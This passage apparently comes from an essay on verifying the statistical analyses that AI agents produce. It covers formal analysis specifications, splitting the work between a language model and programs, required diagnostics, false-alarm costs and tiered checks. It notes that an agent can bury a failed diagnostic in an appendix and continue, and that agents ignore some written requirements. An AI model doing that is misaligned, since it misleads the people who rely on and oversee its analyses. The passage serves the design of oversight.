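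The requirement about dates would catch "days since cancellation", which no rule in the workflow grammar can catch. But it works only if the database stores when each event happened.

*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) takes this idea further for studies that test hypotheses. Researchers write the study design and analysis plan as a program, and a compiler checks that the parts are compatible before anyone collects outcomes. For some designs, the system can also prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the planned analysis keeps false positives below a stated rate. The proof depends on the stated assumptions, so it no longer applies if, for example, the plan assumes that patients are independent but the trial enrols siblings. The system's reports therefore separate guarantees that it has proved from those that rest on conditions, on cited work or only on the researcher's assertion.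 In a case study of a real clinical trial, the language could express only part of the published plan.

Some parts of a specification will always be in ordinary language. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) divides the work accordingly for tables in clinical trial reports. A language model matches row labels that are worded differently but mean the same thing, and ordinary programs check the numbers. The model does no arithmetic, but if it matches labels wrongly, the programs will check the wrong numbers.

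A specification can also require diagnostics, such as a test of proportional hazards, a count of rows after every join or the model's score without its strongest feature. Requiring them guards against omissions, which reviewers often overlook. Software can easily reject a report that lacks a diagnostic. Judging whether the result is acceptable is harder, and an agent can report a failed test in an appendix and continue the analysis.

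Writing a requirement down doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. In the eye study, a detailed plan mostly fixed the selection of eyes but didn't keep the injection count out of the model. In Mehta's tests, asking for a plan before each repair barely changed the results. Requirements are more useful when a program checks them against the finished table or formula.

Writing requirements and investigating alarms also takes time. Suppose a company runs 20 checks on each analysis, and each check independently raises a false alarm in 2% of sound analyses. A sound analysis then has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of triggering at least one false alarm. Fifty sound analyses a day would produce about 20 false alarms, which would take five hours to investigate at 15 minutes each. People who spend that long on false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

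One way to limit this drawback is to stop a run only when one of the most reliable checks fails. Dip and colleagues distinguish exact checks, which a correct data service can never fail, from learned checks, which their system derives from past responses and which can raise false alarms. If a result fails an exact check, the system withholds it. If it fails a learned check that might be wrong too often, the agent still receives the data, with a warning about the specific problem. The subscription company could likewise stop an analysis when a join duplicates an order, but only add a warning when average spending is higher than in any earlier month.
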